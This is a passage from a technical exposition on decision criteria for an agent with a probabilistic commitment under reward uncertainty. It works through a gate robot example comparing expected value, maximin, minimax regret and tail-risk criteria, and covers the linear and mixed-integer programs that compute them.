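The reduction also fails once the robot acts on what it learns, because it then visits different states under different hypotheses. A robot that plans for the mean reward never inspects, because it counts the 0.5 penalty for inspecting but not the possible gain.

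Minimizing average regret leads a robot to the same choice as maximizing expected value, whatever the benchmark. A policy's average regret is the average benchmark value, Σₖ μₖ V*ₖ, minus the policy's expected value, and the first term is the same for every policy. The benchmark affects the choice only when the robot minimizes its largest regret.

### Percentiles and tails

Two further standards use a prior but give extra attention to bad cases. Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed the *percentile criterion*, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes as a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − ε over the unknown parameters. For a provider with a commitment, it becomes

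max y, over all numbers y and all π in Π_c, such that Pr(Vₖ(π) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is the prior's. The provider looks for the highest value y that its policy will reach, except under hypotheses with a total probability of at most ε.

*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains that this criterion addresses a weakness of expected value, which ignores the risk from unknown parameters. At full confidence, the criterion becomes maximin. With two equally likely hypotheses, it is already maximin for any ε below 0.5, because the robot cannot disregard either one. At ε = 0.5, the robot could disregard R2 and go to X. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) requires a failure probability below one half, because above that the planner would be seeking risk.

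A small change in ε can change the choice. Suppose the robot gives R1 a probability of 0.9. With ε = 0.05 it must guard against R2, so it chooses Z, for a guaranteed value of 3. With ε = 0.1 it may disregard R2, so it chooses X and gets 6 with probability 0.9. It would still choose X if X had a value of −1,000 under R2, because the criterion limits how often the robot falls short of y but not by how much. Regan and Boutilier find the approach somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but object that it is neither fully Bayesian nor a bound on performance.

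The size of the shortfall does count in a blend of average and *tail value*, which is the average value over the worst ε share of the prior probability:

max (1 − λ) Σₖ μₖ Vₖ(π) + λ T(π), over all π in Π_c,

where T(π) = max over y of { y − (1/ε) Σₖ μₖ max(0, y − Vₖ(π)) }.

The weight λ runs from 0, which gives expected value, to 1, which counts only the tail. In the case with probability 0.9 on R1, when ε = 0.2, the worst fifth of the probability consists of 0.1 from R2 and 0.1 from R1. The policy that uses X therefore has a tail value of (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5. If X carried a penalty of 1,000 under R2, the policy's value under R2 would be −499, and its tail value would drop to −246.5.

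In the original example, with even odds and ε = 0.5, the tail value is the lower of V₁ and V₂. The policy that uses X scores 3.5 − 2.5λ and the one that uses Z scores 3, so the robot switches from X to Z when λ passes 0.2. Whoever sets λ has to decide how much average reward to give up for a better result in the bad case.

### What regret should compare with

The benchmarks of 6 and 4 belong to a robot that knows the true reward and still keeps its promise. A robot with no promise to keep could earn 10 under R1 and 6 under R2. Measured against those figures, the regrets are

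10 − V₁ = 9 − 10x − 4z and 6 − V₂ = 5 − 6y − 4z.

The best policy now has x = 0.4 and z = 0.1, and both regrets are 4.6. This is the minimum, since the same weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 − 3 = 4.6. The robot earns 5.4 under R1 and 1.4 under R2, compared with 4.2 and 2.2 under the committed benchmark.

The choice moves toward X because keeping the promise loses more reward under R1. A robot that knows its reward loses 4 by keeping the promise if R1 is true (6 instead of 10) and 2 if R2 is true (4 instead of 6). The uncommitted benchmark counts these losses as regret, although no permitted policy can avoid them, and the robot then favors R1 to compensate for the larger loss. If the loss were the same under both hypotheses, the two benchmarks would lead to the same policy.

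Zhang and colleagues (2017) use the committed benchmark. They do not argue for defining regret this way, and add only that a linear program finds each benchmark efficiently. The choice has precedents outside planning. For example, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), on choosing treatments from imperfect data, also measures regret against the best policy within the permitted class.

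Once the promise is binding, the committed benchmark seems better. Suppose R2 turns out to be true. A robot that had known this could have earned 4 without breaking the promise. The policy chosen with the uncommitted benchmark earns 1.4, a loss of 2.6 that is due entirely to the robot's uncertainty. The uncommitted benchmark measures how far the robot falls short of one that never promised anything. An owner may want to know that before making the promise, but afterward the figure shouldn't influence how the robot keeps the promise.

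### Where a prior comes from

Calculating a policy's expected value requires a prior over the possible reward functions, which Zhang and colleagues (2016) assume is known. According to Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes's *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Bayesian methods generally need a distribution over the possible MDPs, while a planner concerned with worst-case regret needs only a set of examples that covers the possibilities adequately. A company with records of the robot's earlier shifts can estimate a prior by counting how often each reward function applied, but a designer who is unsure what one particular person wants has no such records to use.

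If every hypothesis gets equal probability, the result depends on how the designer writes the list. Suppose she enters R2 twice, in two versions that differ only in the third decimal place, and gives each of the three entries a probability of one third. R1's probability falls from one half to one third, the average reward at X falls from 5 to about 3.3, and the robot leaves X, although nobody has learned anything about the sites. Entering a hypothesis twice does not affect maximin or minimax regret.

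One defense of expected value is that the robot often needs only a rough prior to use it. If R1 has probability q, the expected rewards are 10q at X, 6(1 − q) at Y and 4 at Z. X is best whenever q is above 0.4, so people who put R1 at 0.45 and at 0.95 would give the robot the same instructions. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.4 or of one third, below which Y replaces Z as the best choice.

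A Bayesian can also reply that worst-case planners have an implicit prior. Grand-Clément proves that when only the reward is uncertain and the possible rewards form a convex set, the best guaranteed value equals the value of the best policy for the least favorable reward in the set. The same holds for a finite list of hypotheses if one adds all their weighted averages. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its minimum is still at one of the original hypotheses. The commitment adds one more linear constraint on the occupancy measures, and the proof still works. In the gate example, the least favorable averages give R1 a weight between one third and 0.4, so a maximin robot behaves like one that maximizes expected value and assigns R1 a probability of, say, 35%. The minimax-regret policy is likewise one of the best policies for q = 0.4, where X and Z tie.

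If the robot has good evidence for 0.5, it should act on that rather than on 0.4. The worst-case planner's 0.4 is a result of its calculation, not an estimate. Its guarantee of 3, or of a regret no larger than 1.8, holds even if the evidence is wrong.

### Caution and far-fetched hypotheses

Maximin is often criticized as too cautious. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), Xu and Mannor warned that worst-case analysis may produce overly conservative policies, and studied how much robustness to trade for ordinary performance. Rigter and colleagues add that such policies can do badly in most of the scenarios that could occur. If R1 had a probability of 0.99, the gate robot could earn 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95 on average by using X, but a maximin robot would still go to Z and earn 3.

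Maximin is also sensitive to hypotheses under which the robot can do little good whatever it does. Suppose we add a reward function R3 under which the gate still gives a reward of 2 and all three sites give 0. Working at a site can now only lower the worst case, so a maximin robot goes to the gate on every shift and gets 2. This is 1 more than its old policy would get under R3, but at least 1 less under both R1 and R2.

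A minimax-regret robot doesn't change its policy. If R3 is true, the best it could have earned is 2 and its old policy earns 1, so its regret is 1, below the 1.8 it already accepts. This fits Regan and Boutilier's argument for regret, which is that a policy counts as bad under some reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward.

Minimax regret is vulnerable to a different kind of far-fetched hypothesis, one with very high stakes. If R3 is replaced by a reward function that gives 2 at the gate, 0 at X, 4 at Z and 90 at Y, the best committed policy would earn 1 + 45 = 46 under it. To minimize its largest regret, the robot now goes to Y with probability 0.45 and to X with probability 0.05, which gives a regret of 4.5 under both R1 and the new hypothesis. It does this even if the chance of earning 90 at Y is one in a million. A maximin robot keeps choosing Z, which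 still guarantees 3.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that adding an MDP to the list can never reduce minimax regret. For the same reason, adding one can never raise the guaranteed value under maximin. Designers who use either standard must therefore decide which hypotheses are too unlikely to list, which is a crude judgment about probabilities. Under expected value, a one-in-a-million hypothesis can stay on the list because it adds only 0.00009 to the average reward at Y.

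Maximin still makes sense for an agent that has to reach some minimum. If the robot needs an average of 2.5 per shift to pay for its own upkeep, maximin is the only one of the three standards in the table whose policy earns at least that much under both rewards. The minimax-regret policy earns only 2.2 if R2 is true.

A designer can also set a limit on regret and use other criteria to choose among the policies that meet it. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, object that judging policies by either the average or the worst case can favor one whose reward is far below the optimum under some model. They limit the loss under every plausible model, then keep as many actions open as the limit allows, so that a person can choose among them. In a case study on treating high blood pressure, they set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (years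 of life weighted by health) and could offer alternatives to 93.6% of about 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment.

For the gate robot, several policies keep regret within a limit of 2. The one with the highest average reward has x = 0.25 and z = 0.25. It earns 4.5 under R1 and 2 under R2, for an average of 3.25, and its regrets are 1.5 and 2. This standard suits someone who partly trusts the prior and wants protection in case it is wrong, but that person must say how large a loss is acceptable.

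### Jobs that the robot would never take

Regret depends on which alternatives are available, including those the robot rejects. Suppose we add a fourth site, W, which has a reward of −3 under R1 and 8 under R2. Its average reward is 2.5, so a robot that maximizes expected value still goes to X, and a maximin robot still goes to Z. A minimax-regret robot doesn't go to W either, but it changes its mix of X and Z from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.4.

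This happens because W raises the benchmark under R2 from 4 to 5. The old policy would now have a regret of 2.8 if R2 were true. The robot moves 0.1 from X to Z, which brings both regrets to 2.4. Many people find it irrational for a job nobody would take to affect the choice between two others, as if a diner switched from fish to chicken on hearing that the restaurant also serves steak.

A defender of regret can answer that, because of W, the robot misses a larger opportunity if R2 is true, and an owner who looks back on the shift will notice. That should matter if the owner cares about missed opportunities, but if the owner cares only about earnings, it is hard to see why W should have any influence.

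The same objection gives another reason to prefer the committed benchmark. Under the uncommitted benchmark, policies that the robot has promised not to follow affect its choice among those it may follow. The committed benchmark at least limits this influence to policies the robot may follow.

### Putting the rewards on a common scale

All these standards compare numbers from different reward functions, which makes sense only if a reward of 1 means the same under each. Within a single reward function, though, an agent's best policies stay the same if one multiplies all the rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them, as Grand-Clément notes. This also holds for the best policies that keep a commitment. Someone who watches an expert act perfectly under R2 therefore can't tell R2 from a version with every reward tripled.

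The gate robot's choice, however, depends on which version is on its list. With R2 tripled, the gate pays 6, X nothing, Y 18 and Z 12 under that hypothesis, while R1 stays as it was. All three standards now give a different answer:

| Standard | Original rewards | R2 tripled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | X 0.5 | Y 0.5 |
| Maximin | Z 0.5 | X 1/3, Z 1/6 |
| Minimax regret | X 0.2, Z 0.3 | Z 0.5 |

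A robot that maximizes expected value moves to the job that is best under R2, because the choice of job now affects the reward more there. A maximin robot shifts toward X instead, because Z now yields 12 under R2 and only 4 under R1, which makes R1 the worse case for Z. It shifts until it gets 5 under both. The minimax-regret robot moves from X to Z because its losses under R2 have also tripled.

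Adding a constant to one reward does less harm. If the reward for every job rises by 3 under R2, the average reward of each job rises by 1.5, and expected value leads to the same choice as before. The regrets don't change, since the benchmark rises along with the policy's value. Only the maximin robot changes its policy. Its earnings under R2 are no longer its worst case, so it moves to x = 0.3 and z = 0.2 and earns 4.8 under both rewards. Expected value and minimax regret therefore need the rewards to share a unit, while maximin also needs them to share a zero.

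When the hypotheses describe different circumstances for one agent with one currency, the rewards are already on a common scale. The seller who may or may not receive better orders counts dollars either way. A common scale is much harder to establish when the hypotheses are guesses about what a person wants. The evidence may then consist of choices, which don't determine the unit or the zero of the reward scale, or of statements from someone who, as Regan and Boutilier observe, can rarely say how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

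One possible remedy is to rescale each reward function so that the best permitted policy has value 1 and the worst has value 0. For the gate robot, permitted values run from 1 to 6 under R1 and from 1 to 4 under R2. After rescaling, the policy that uses X scores 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.4 and about 0.67. With even odds, Z has the highest average, about 0.53 against 0.5 for X and Y, so a robot that maximizes expected rescaled value would switch from X to Z.

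This rescaling stipulates that the two hypotheses are equally important. If R1 describes a busy day on which good work is worth more, rescaling discards the information that made X attractive. It also lets jobs nobody would take affect the choice again. Suppose the robot could do a disastrous job with a reward of −90 under R1 and 0 under R2. The worst permitted value under R1 would fall to −44. X, Y and Z would then have rescaled scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.94 under R1, and because these are so close, the robot would choose Y.

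## Computing one fixed policy

An agent can choose its whole policy before it starts and then ignore whatever it learns about the reward. It may earn less reward than an agent that adapts, but the policy is much easier to compute, and other people can examine it in advance. Rigter and colleagues mention medical decisions, where regulators have to scrutinize a policy before anyone uses it.

### A linear program for each standard

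To maximize expected value, the agent plans for the mean reward. Zhang and colleagues write this as a linear program over the occupancy measure x:

maximize Σ x(s, a) [Σₖ μₖ Rₖ(s, a)]

subject to the flow equations and the commitment constraint.

This program was run on the rover that collects rocks and has to leave the area on time. The largest grid tested had seven by seven cells, eight rocks and 49 steps. The program took 8 seconds on it, and the rover earned 28 on average. The rover gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the area, so if it ignored the rocks and stayed as long as its commitments allowed, it would earn 7 before the first deadline and 21 on average after that, also 28 in total. The plan apparently gained nothing from the rocks, because a rover that doesn't react to what it learns can't pick out the good ones.

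For maximin, the agent needs the values of its policy under all the hypotheses, and one occupancy measure gives them all: Vₖ = Σ x(s, a) Rₖ(s, a). The agent keeps the same constraints and solves

maximize t, subject to t ≤ Σ x(s, a) Rₖ(s, a) for k = 1, …, K.

The number t can be at most the smallest of the K values, so maximizing t gives the solution with the best guaranteed value. Grand-Clément proves that using past states and actions would not raise this value, because any policy that uses them has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state.

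Minimax regret takes K + 1 linear programs. The first K compute the benchmarks V*ₖ, each with a single reward function and the commitment constraint. The last one finds the policy:

minimize m, subject to V*ₖ − Σ x(s, a) Rₖ(s, a) ≤ m for k = 1, …, K,

again with the flow equations and the commitment constraint. In the gate example, let g, x, y and z be the probabilities of going to the gate, X, Y and Z. The benchmarks are 6 and 4, and the program is

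minimize m

subject to

6 − 2g − 10x − 4z ≤ m,

4 − 2g − 6y − 4z ≤ m,

g + x + y + z = 1, g ≥ 0.5, and x, y, z ≥ 0.

The solution is the minimax-regret policy from before, with m = 1.8.

Most solvers also report how fast m would change if the promised probability went up, but here that figure is misleading because it holds the benchmarks fixed. With the benchmarks at 6 and 4, raising the promised probability by 0.01 increases m by 0.02. But the stricter promise also lowers the benchmarks to 5.92 and 3.96, and once the robot recomputes them, its minimax regret is 0.036 lower than before. For a promised probability p, the minimax regret in this example is 3.6(1 − p), which reaches zero at p = 1, where the robot has no choice left. A low regret therefore doesn't mean that the robot earns a high reward.

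The maximin program can also return a needlessly bad policy when several policies tie. Suppose we add a hypothesis under which every job pays 1. Every policy that keeps the promise now has a worst-case value of 1, so the solver may return the policy that sends the robot to the gate on every shift. That policy earns 2 under R1 and R2, while the policy that uses Z earns 3 under both. Grand-Clément proves that at least one maximin policy is not dominated and finds one by maximizing the sum of the values among the tied policies. This requires solving a second linear program with t fixed at its best value.

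### Rewards that satisfy linear bounds

A designer often can't list the possible reward functions but can state limits on them, for example that the reward for a job is between 0 and 10. The possible reward functions then form a continuous set. Regan and Boutilier describe such a set with linear inequalities, each of which may involve several rewards.

Suppose the robot knows that the reward is 2 for the gate and 4 for Z. The work at X and Y is worth a and b respectively, and the robot knows only that a + b = 10 and that neither is negative. It has again promised to open the gate with probability 0.5.

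A policy that goes to X with probability x and to Y with probability y earns xa + yb from these two sites. Take any number λ that is no larger than x or y. Then

xa + yb ≥ λa + λb = 10λ,

so 10λ is a guaranteed minimum. The best such guarantee sets λ to the smaller of x and y. It is exact, because all the work may be at the site the robot visits less often. The robot can therefore maximize 2g + 10λ + 4z, subject to λ ≤ x and λ ≤ y. It goes to X and Y with probability 0.25 each, which guarantees 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. Using Z guarantees only 3.

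This is an example of linear programming duality. Let r be the list of all the reward numbers, x the matching list of occupancies, and Ar ≥ b the bounds on r. The worst-case value of a policy is the minimum of r·x over all r that satisfy the bounds. Any list of nonnegative numbers λ with Aᵀλ = x proves that r·x = λ·(Ar) ≥ λ·b, and the best such proof gives exactly the minimum. The maximin program becomes

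maximize b·λ, subject to Aᵀλ = x and λ ≥ 0,

with the flow equations and the commitment constraint on x as before. The search for the worst reward has become a search for the best proof, which is also a maximization, so one linear program can do both. Grand-Clément extends the method to sets described by finitely many convex constraints, provided the same kind of duality holds.

In such problems, a fixed policy may guarantee as much as one that adapts. If the work is split evenly, X and Y yield 5 each, and even a robot that knew this from the start could earn only 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 while keeping its promise. Learning therefore cannot guarantee more than the fixed policy does. Grand-Clément proves this for every set of rewards that is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that the set includes all weighted averages of its members. The result fails for a short list of rewards. If the robot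 knew that all the work was at X or all of it was at Y, it would gain from finding out which.

### Why minimax regret is harder

Let V*(r) be the best committed value under r, so that the robot's regret is V*(r) − r·x. In the example, the policy that divides its time evenly between X and Y earns 3.5 whatever the split. If X pays a, the best committed policy earns 1 + 0.5 × max(a, 10 − a), so the regret is

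0.5 × max(a, 10 − a) − 2.5.

This is zero at a = 5 and rises to 2.5 at both a = 0 and a = 10. The planner has to check both ends to find the largest regret.

Larger problems can have a great many such ends to check. V*(r) is the largest of many linear functions of r, one for each policy, so the regret reaches its maximum at a corner of the reward set. If each of 50 reward numbers has its own upper and lower bound, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a million billion. Maximin avoids this search because r·x is linear in r, so duality gives its minimum without listing the corners.

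Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. Requiring the policy to keep a commitment doesn't make the problem easier in general, because a commitment with probability zero rules out no policies and leaves the original problem unchanged. Minimax regret is easy to compute for a finite list of reward functions only because the list contains every reward function the planner has to check.

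Planners often simplify a long problem by working backward one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier warn that this overstates regret, because it lets an imaginary adversary choose new rewards at each step. Rigter and colleagues use such a method for problems with uncertain costs and transitions, and present it as exact when the uncertainties for different actions are independent.

Even then, the method can overstate regret for an agent that randomizes. Suppose two jobs each pay 0 or 1, independently. If a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected regret is at most 0.5, whatever the two rewards are. But an adversary that sets the rewards after the toss can make the chosen job pay 0 and the other pay 1, so the regret is 1. This matters because a provider with a commitment often has to randomize.

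When the uncertainties depend on each other, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary choose again only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate figure but takes longer to compute.

### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier compute minimax regret exactly, for problems without a commitment, by adding constraints only as they need them. They imagine a game in which the planner chooses a policy f, and an adversary then chooses a reward function r and a comparison policy g to make the planner's regret as large as possible. (Here f and g stand for the occupancy measures of the two policies.) The method goes as follows:

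1. Keep a short list of pairs (r, g). Find the policy f with the smallest m for which r·g − r·f ≤ m holds for every pair on the list. This *master problem* is a linear program.
2. Search the whole reward set for the pair that gives this f the largest regret. This is the adversary's *subproblem*.
3. If that regret equals m, stop. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list and go back to step 1.

The true minimax regret lies between the master problem's m and the regret from the subproblem. The first can be too low because the master problem's adversary has only a few pairs to choose from, and the second can be too high because it is the largest regret of a particular policy, which may not be the best one. If the planner runs out of time, the best policy's largest regret is lower than that policy's by at most the difference between the two values.

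The method also works with the commitment, as long as both policies keep it. In the example with work worth 10 at X and Y, suppose the list starts with the reward function that puts all the work at X, paired with its best committed policy, which earns 6. The master problem returns this same policy, with m = 0. The adversary then moves all the work to Y, where the best committed policy earns 6 and the robot earns 1, for a regret of 5. With both pairs on the list, the master problem returns a policy that divides the robot's time evenly between X and Y, with m = 2.5. The adversary's maximum regret is now also 2.5, so the method stops.

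The subproblem is the hard part. The adversary chooses both r and g, so r·g is a product of two unknowns and the problem isn't linear. Regan and Boutilier replace r·g with the value of the best policy under r. They then add a variable for each action in each state and require it to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, the adversary's policy takes that action, and a constraint sets the state's value equal to the action's value. The result is a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such programs can take very long to solve.

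In tests on 20 random problems with 10 states and five actions, the gap between the two regret figures shrank quickly at first. But the running time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier conclude that the exact method is practical only for small problems. They also tried a shortcut that lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. Its average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. Each minimax-regret computation with the shortcut took less than 3 seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which computing resources are divided between two servers.

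The shortcut's adversary may not find the worst reward function, so the policy's largest regret may be higher than the figure the shortcut gives. A planner who wants a guarantee can use the shortcut to find a policy and then solve the exact subproblem once for that policy.

### Holding the comparison policy to the promise

Adding a commitment to the master problem takes one more linear constraint. The subproblem needs a larger change, because otherwise the adversary would compare the robot with policies that the robot has promised not to follow.

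Adding the commitment constraint to the adversary's program can understate the regret, because the program's 0-or-1 variables allow only deterministic comparison policies. In the example with work at X and Y, the only deterministic policy that keeps the promise goes to the gate every time and earns 2. If the robot divides its time between the gate and X, and all the work turns out to be at Y, it earns 1 and the program gives a regret of 1. The correct regret is 5, because a robot that knew the reward could have tossed a coin between the gate and Y and earned 6.

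To find the right comparison policy, one can turn the commitment into a bonus β for being in a target state at the deadline. By duality,

V*(r) = min over β ≥ 0 of [the best value under r with the bonus, and without a commitment, minus ρβ].

Under R1 in the original gate example, the right bonus is 8, which makes the gate worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as X. Subtracting 0.5 × 8 from 10 leaves 6, the committed benchmark. A robot sure of R1 loses 0.08 for each extra 0.01 of probability it promises, which also matches the bonus of 8.

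In the adversary's program, β becomes another unknown. The comparison policy may now randomize, but only between actions that are equally good once the bonus is included. One more 0-or-1 variable ensures that either β is zero or the comparison policy reaches the target with exactly the promised probability. The program is still mixed-integer and only slightly larger. A planner with a finite list of reward functions doesn't need any of this.

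*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a more general setting. It shows that planning for the worst reward and planning under constraints are both special cases of one game over occupancy measures. In the first case the adversary chooses the reward, and in the second it chooses the penalty for breaking each constraint. For the gate robot, the penalty alone doesn't determine a policy. With a bonus of 8, the gate and X are equally good, so a robot that considered only the bonus could go to X every time. The commitment constraint is still needed to determine how often the robot goes to the gate.

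### Policies that are best for some reward

If the comparison policy g were fixed, the subproblem would be a linear program in which the adversary maximizes r·g − r·f over the allowed rewards. So if the planner had a list of all the comparison policies that could matter, it could solve one linear program for each and keep the largest regret.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, use such a list. It contains the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set, because the adversary always compares the planner with the best policy for the reward it has chosen. They call these policies *nondominated*, which is not quite the same as undominated in the earlier sense. For example, the policy that divides its time between the gate and Z is undominated, but it is optimal only for some weighted averages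 of R1 and R2, not for R1 or R2 itself.

The difference matters for Xu and Mannor's method, which solves the whole problem as one linear program by searching over mixtures of nondominated policies. This works when the reward set is convex. If the set contained only R1 and R2, the list of nondominated policies would leave out Z, and the best mixture of the two remaining policies would have a largest regret of 1.875, slightly worse than the optimum of 1.8.

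The list can be very long. With five actions and 16 states, there are 5¹⁶ deterministic policies, about 150 billion. But in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) found an average of only about 30 nondominated policies in random problems of that size when two numbers determined the reward function. With 64 states and four such numbers, they found nearly 11,000.

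Regan and Boutilier build the list with a *witness search*. For each policy on the list, and each action in each state, they use a linear program to search for a reward function under which switching to that action would beat every policy found so far. If one exists, the planner solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the resulting policy to the list. Each search involves the whole list, so the searches slow down as the list grows.

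Oh and Kim instead search the reward set region by region. Each nondominated policy is optimal in some region, whose borders are described by linear inequalities. Their algorithm starts in one region and solves the MDP just across each border to check for a new policy. The work for each region doesn't depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. A faster, approximate version follows random straight lines through the reward set and collects the policies that are optimal along them.

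Neither method needs a complete list to get close to the optimum. Oh and Kim measured how long it took before the error in minimax regret fell below a given level. All their problems had five actions, and they stopped each run after 20 minutes:

| States | Numbers that determine the reward | Nondominated policies | Random lines, error under 10% | Witness search, error under 10% | Random lines, error under 1% |
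| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 2.8 s | 81.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 14.0 s | 205.5 s | 26.2 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 19.2 s | 146.8 s | 32.5 s |

In the largest problems, the random lines had found only about 8% of the nondominated policies when the error fell below 1%. The witness search needed 56 policies, about 0.5% of the total, to bring the error below 10%. It is more selective but takes longer to find each policy.

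These reward functions depend on at most four numbers, far fewer than the 900 separate rewards in the problem with two servers. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that the full list is generally too long to be of much use, so they keep a partial list and add and remove policies as they learn more about the reward.

A provider with a commitment can't reuse a list of policies made without one. For the gate robot, that list would contain "always go to X", "always go to Y" and "always go to Z", and no mixture of these opens the gate. The provider instead needs a list of the best committed policies for each possible reward function, and these policies often randomize. The witness search would need a different test for new policies, since changing one action in one state can break the commitment. Oh and Kim's map should be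 easier to adapt because, as they point out, their border conditions amount to a sensitivity analysis of a linear program, and the best committed policy also comes from a linear program.

### Blending the average with the tail

With a prior, the planner can also maximize the blend of average value and tail value, where the tail covers the worst ε share of the prior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) developed a linear program for this blend in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, intended for an agent that learns what a person wants from demonstrations. The demonstrations usually fit many reward functions, so a Bayesian method draws a large sample of plausible ones, and the program treats each as a hypothesis.

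Let w be the weight on the average. With a commitment added, the program is

maximize w Σₖ μₖ Vₖ + (1 − w) [σ − (1/ε) Σₖ μₖ uₖ]

subject to

uₖ ≥ σ − Vₖ and uₖ ≥ 0 for every k,

with Vₖ = Σ x(s, a) Rₖ(s, a), the flow equations and the commitment constraint. The solver chooses the threshold σ along with the policy, and uₖ is the amount by which the policy falls short of σ under hypothesis k. Each sampled reward function adds one unknown and two constraints. In tests without a commitment, Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. The percentile criterion, by contrast, is NP-hard to optimize even when only the reward is uncertain.

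In the gate example, the robot switched between X and Z at a weight of 0.2 on the tail, which corresponds to w = 0.8. It uses only Z when w is below 0.8 and only X when w is above it. At exactly 0.8, all mixtures of the two tie, so it may use any of them. A designer can't get a compromise between X and Z by adjusting w here, although minimax regret does choose a mixture.

A designer can compute all the possible trade-offs before choosing w. Xu and Mannor did this for ordinary and worst-case performance in their earlier paper on robustness and performance, using parametric linear programming, which follows the solution as a weight like w changes. The designer can then look at the whole curve and decide how much average reward to give up.

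Brown and colleagues tested their program on a factory that has to decide when to replace parts in aging machines. Leaving a machine alone is cheap on average but may turn out very expensive, especially if the machine is old. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. With all the weight on the average, the policy never replaced parts. With all the weight on the tail, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in two of the three younger groups. When the weight was split between the two, the policy gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the tail. The tail contains only 20 reward functions, so the most cautious policies depend heavily on which ones were drawn.

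In a second test, an agent watched a demonstration that kept to the white cells of a grid and avoided the red ones, but didn't show how bad red cells were. When the agent planned for the mean reward, it took a shortcut through red cells. When it put all the weight on the tail, it still crossed one red cell, because white cells were also costly under some of the sampled reward functions, which made a long detour risky too. The program did better on both average and tail than two earlier methods, one that guards against the worst case and one that ignores risk. However, Brown and colleagues scored the methods on reward functions from the distribution their program optimizes over, which gives the program an advantage.

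They also tried measuring each policy by how much it gained or lost compared with the demonstrator. With all the weight on the tail, the resulting policy avoided every red cell, since the demonstrator had never entered one. For a provider with a commitment, this comparison has the same weakness as the uncommitted benchmark, because a demonstrator who had made no promise could earn rewards that the provider has to forgo. The provider can instead use the committed benchmark V*ₖ by replacing Vₖ with Vₖ − V*ₖ throughout the program. The program remains linear because the benchmarks are constants.

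*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the blend to problems with continuous states and actions and unknown transition probabilities by improving a policy in small steps. The method doesn't solve for an occupancy measure, so a provider can't add its commitment as another linear constraint.

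## Bayesian planning that counts on learning the reward

If the gate robot has to keep its promise only on average over the two rewards, inspecting first raises its expected reward from 3.5 to 5.5, after the 0.5 deduction for inspecting. If the promise must hold under each reward separately, inspecting on every shift raises the expected reward to 4.5, and tossing the coin before inspecting raises it to 4.75. Under the average condition, inspecting would raise the expected reward as long as the deduction was less than 2.5.

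The stricter the promise, the less the robot gains by learning. Under the average condition, the gain is 2.5 with no promise, 2 when the promised probability is 0.5, and zero when it is 1.

### Updating on an observed reward

To count on learning, a planner has to describe what the agent may know at each later step. It does so with a *belief* b = ⟨s, μ⟩, which combines the current state s with the current probabilities μ of the reward hypotheses. The agent starts with the prior. When it takes action a, it observes a reward r and a next state s′, and Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

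μ′ₖ = μₖ Pr(r, s′ | s, a, k) / Σⱼ μⱼ Pr(r, s′ | s, a, j).

Each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the observation. If every hypothesis predicts an exact reward for each action and only the reward is uncertain, the transition probabilities cancel. The agent then rules out the hypotheses that predicted the wrong reward and scales up the probabilities of the others to sum to 1. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two predict a reward of 10 while the third predicts 0. A reward of 10 leaves the first two with 0.625 and 0.375.

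Noisy observations change the probabilities without ruling anything out. If the gate robot's inspection is right 80% of the time, a result of "R1" raises the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.8, and X is then worth 8 on average. If the robot goes to X after that result and to the gate after the other, it earns an average of ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 − 0.5 = 4.5, compared with 5.5 for a perfect inspection. With an inspection that is right with probability q, the same plan earns 5q + 0.5, so it beats the fixed policy's 3.5 only if q is above 0.6.

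An agent can also learn from its ordinary work. In the small maze where Zhang and colleagues compared three readings of a promise, the provider starts at the end of a corridor, where it receives a reward of 0.1 per step. There are three equally likely reward functions. As the provider moves down the corridor, the reward is zero under the first, increasingly negative under the second and increasingly positive under the third. Without a promise, the provider's best policy is to take one step, observe the reward, and then either return or carry on. It loses some reward by taking that step in two cases out of three, but what it learns makes up for this on average.

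### The belief MDP

The probabilities of the next belief depend only on the current belief and the action, so beliefs can serve as the states of a new MDP. Its transition probabilities are

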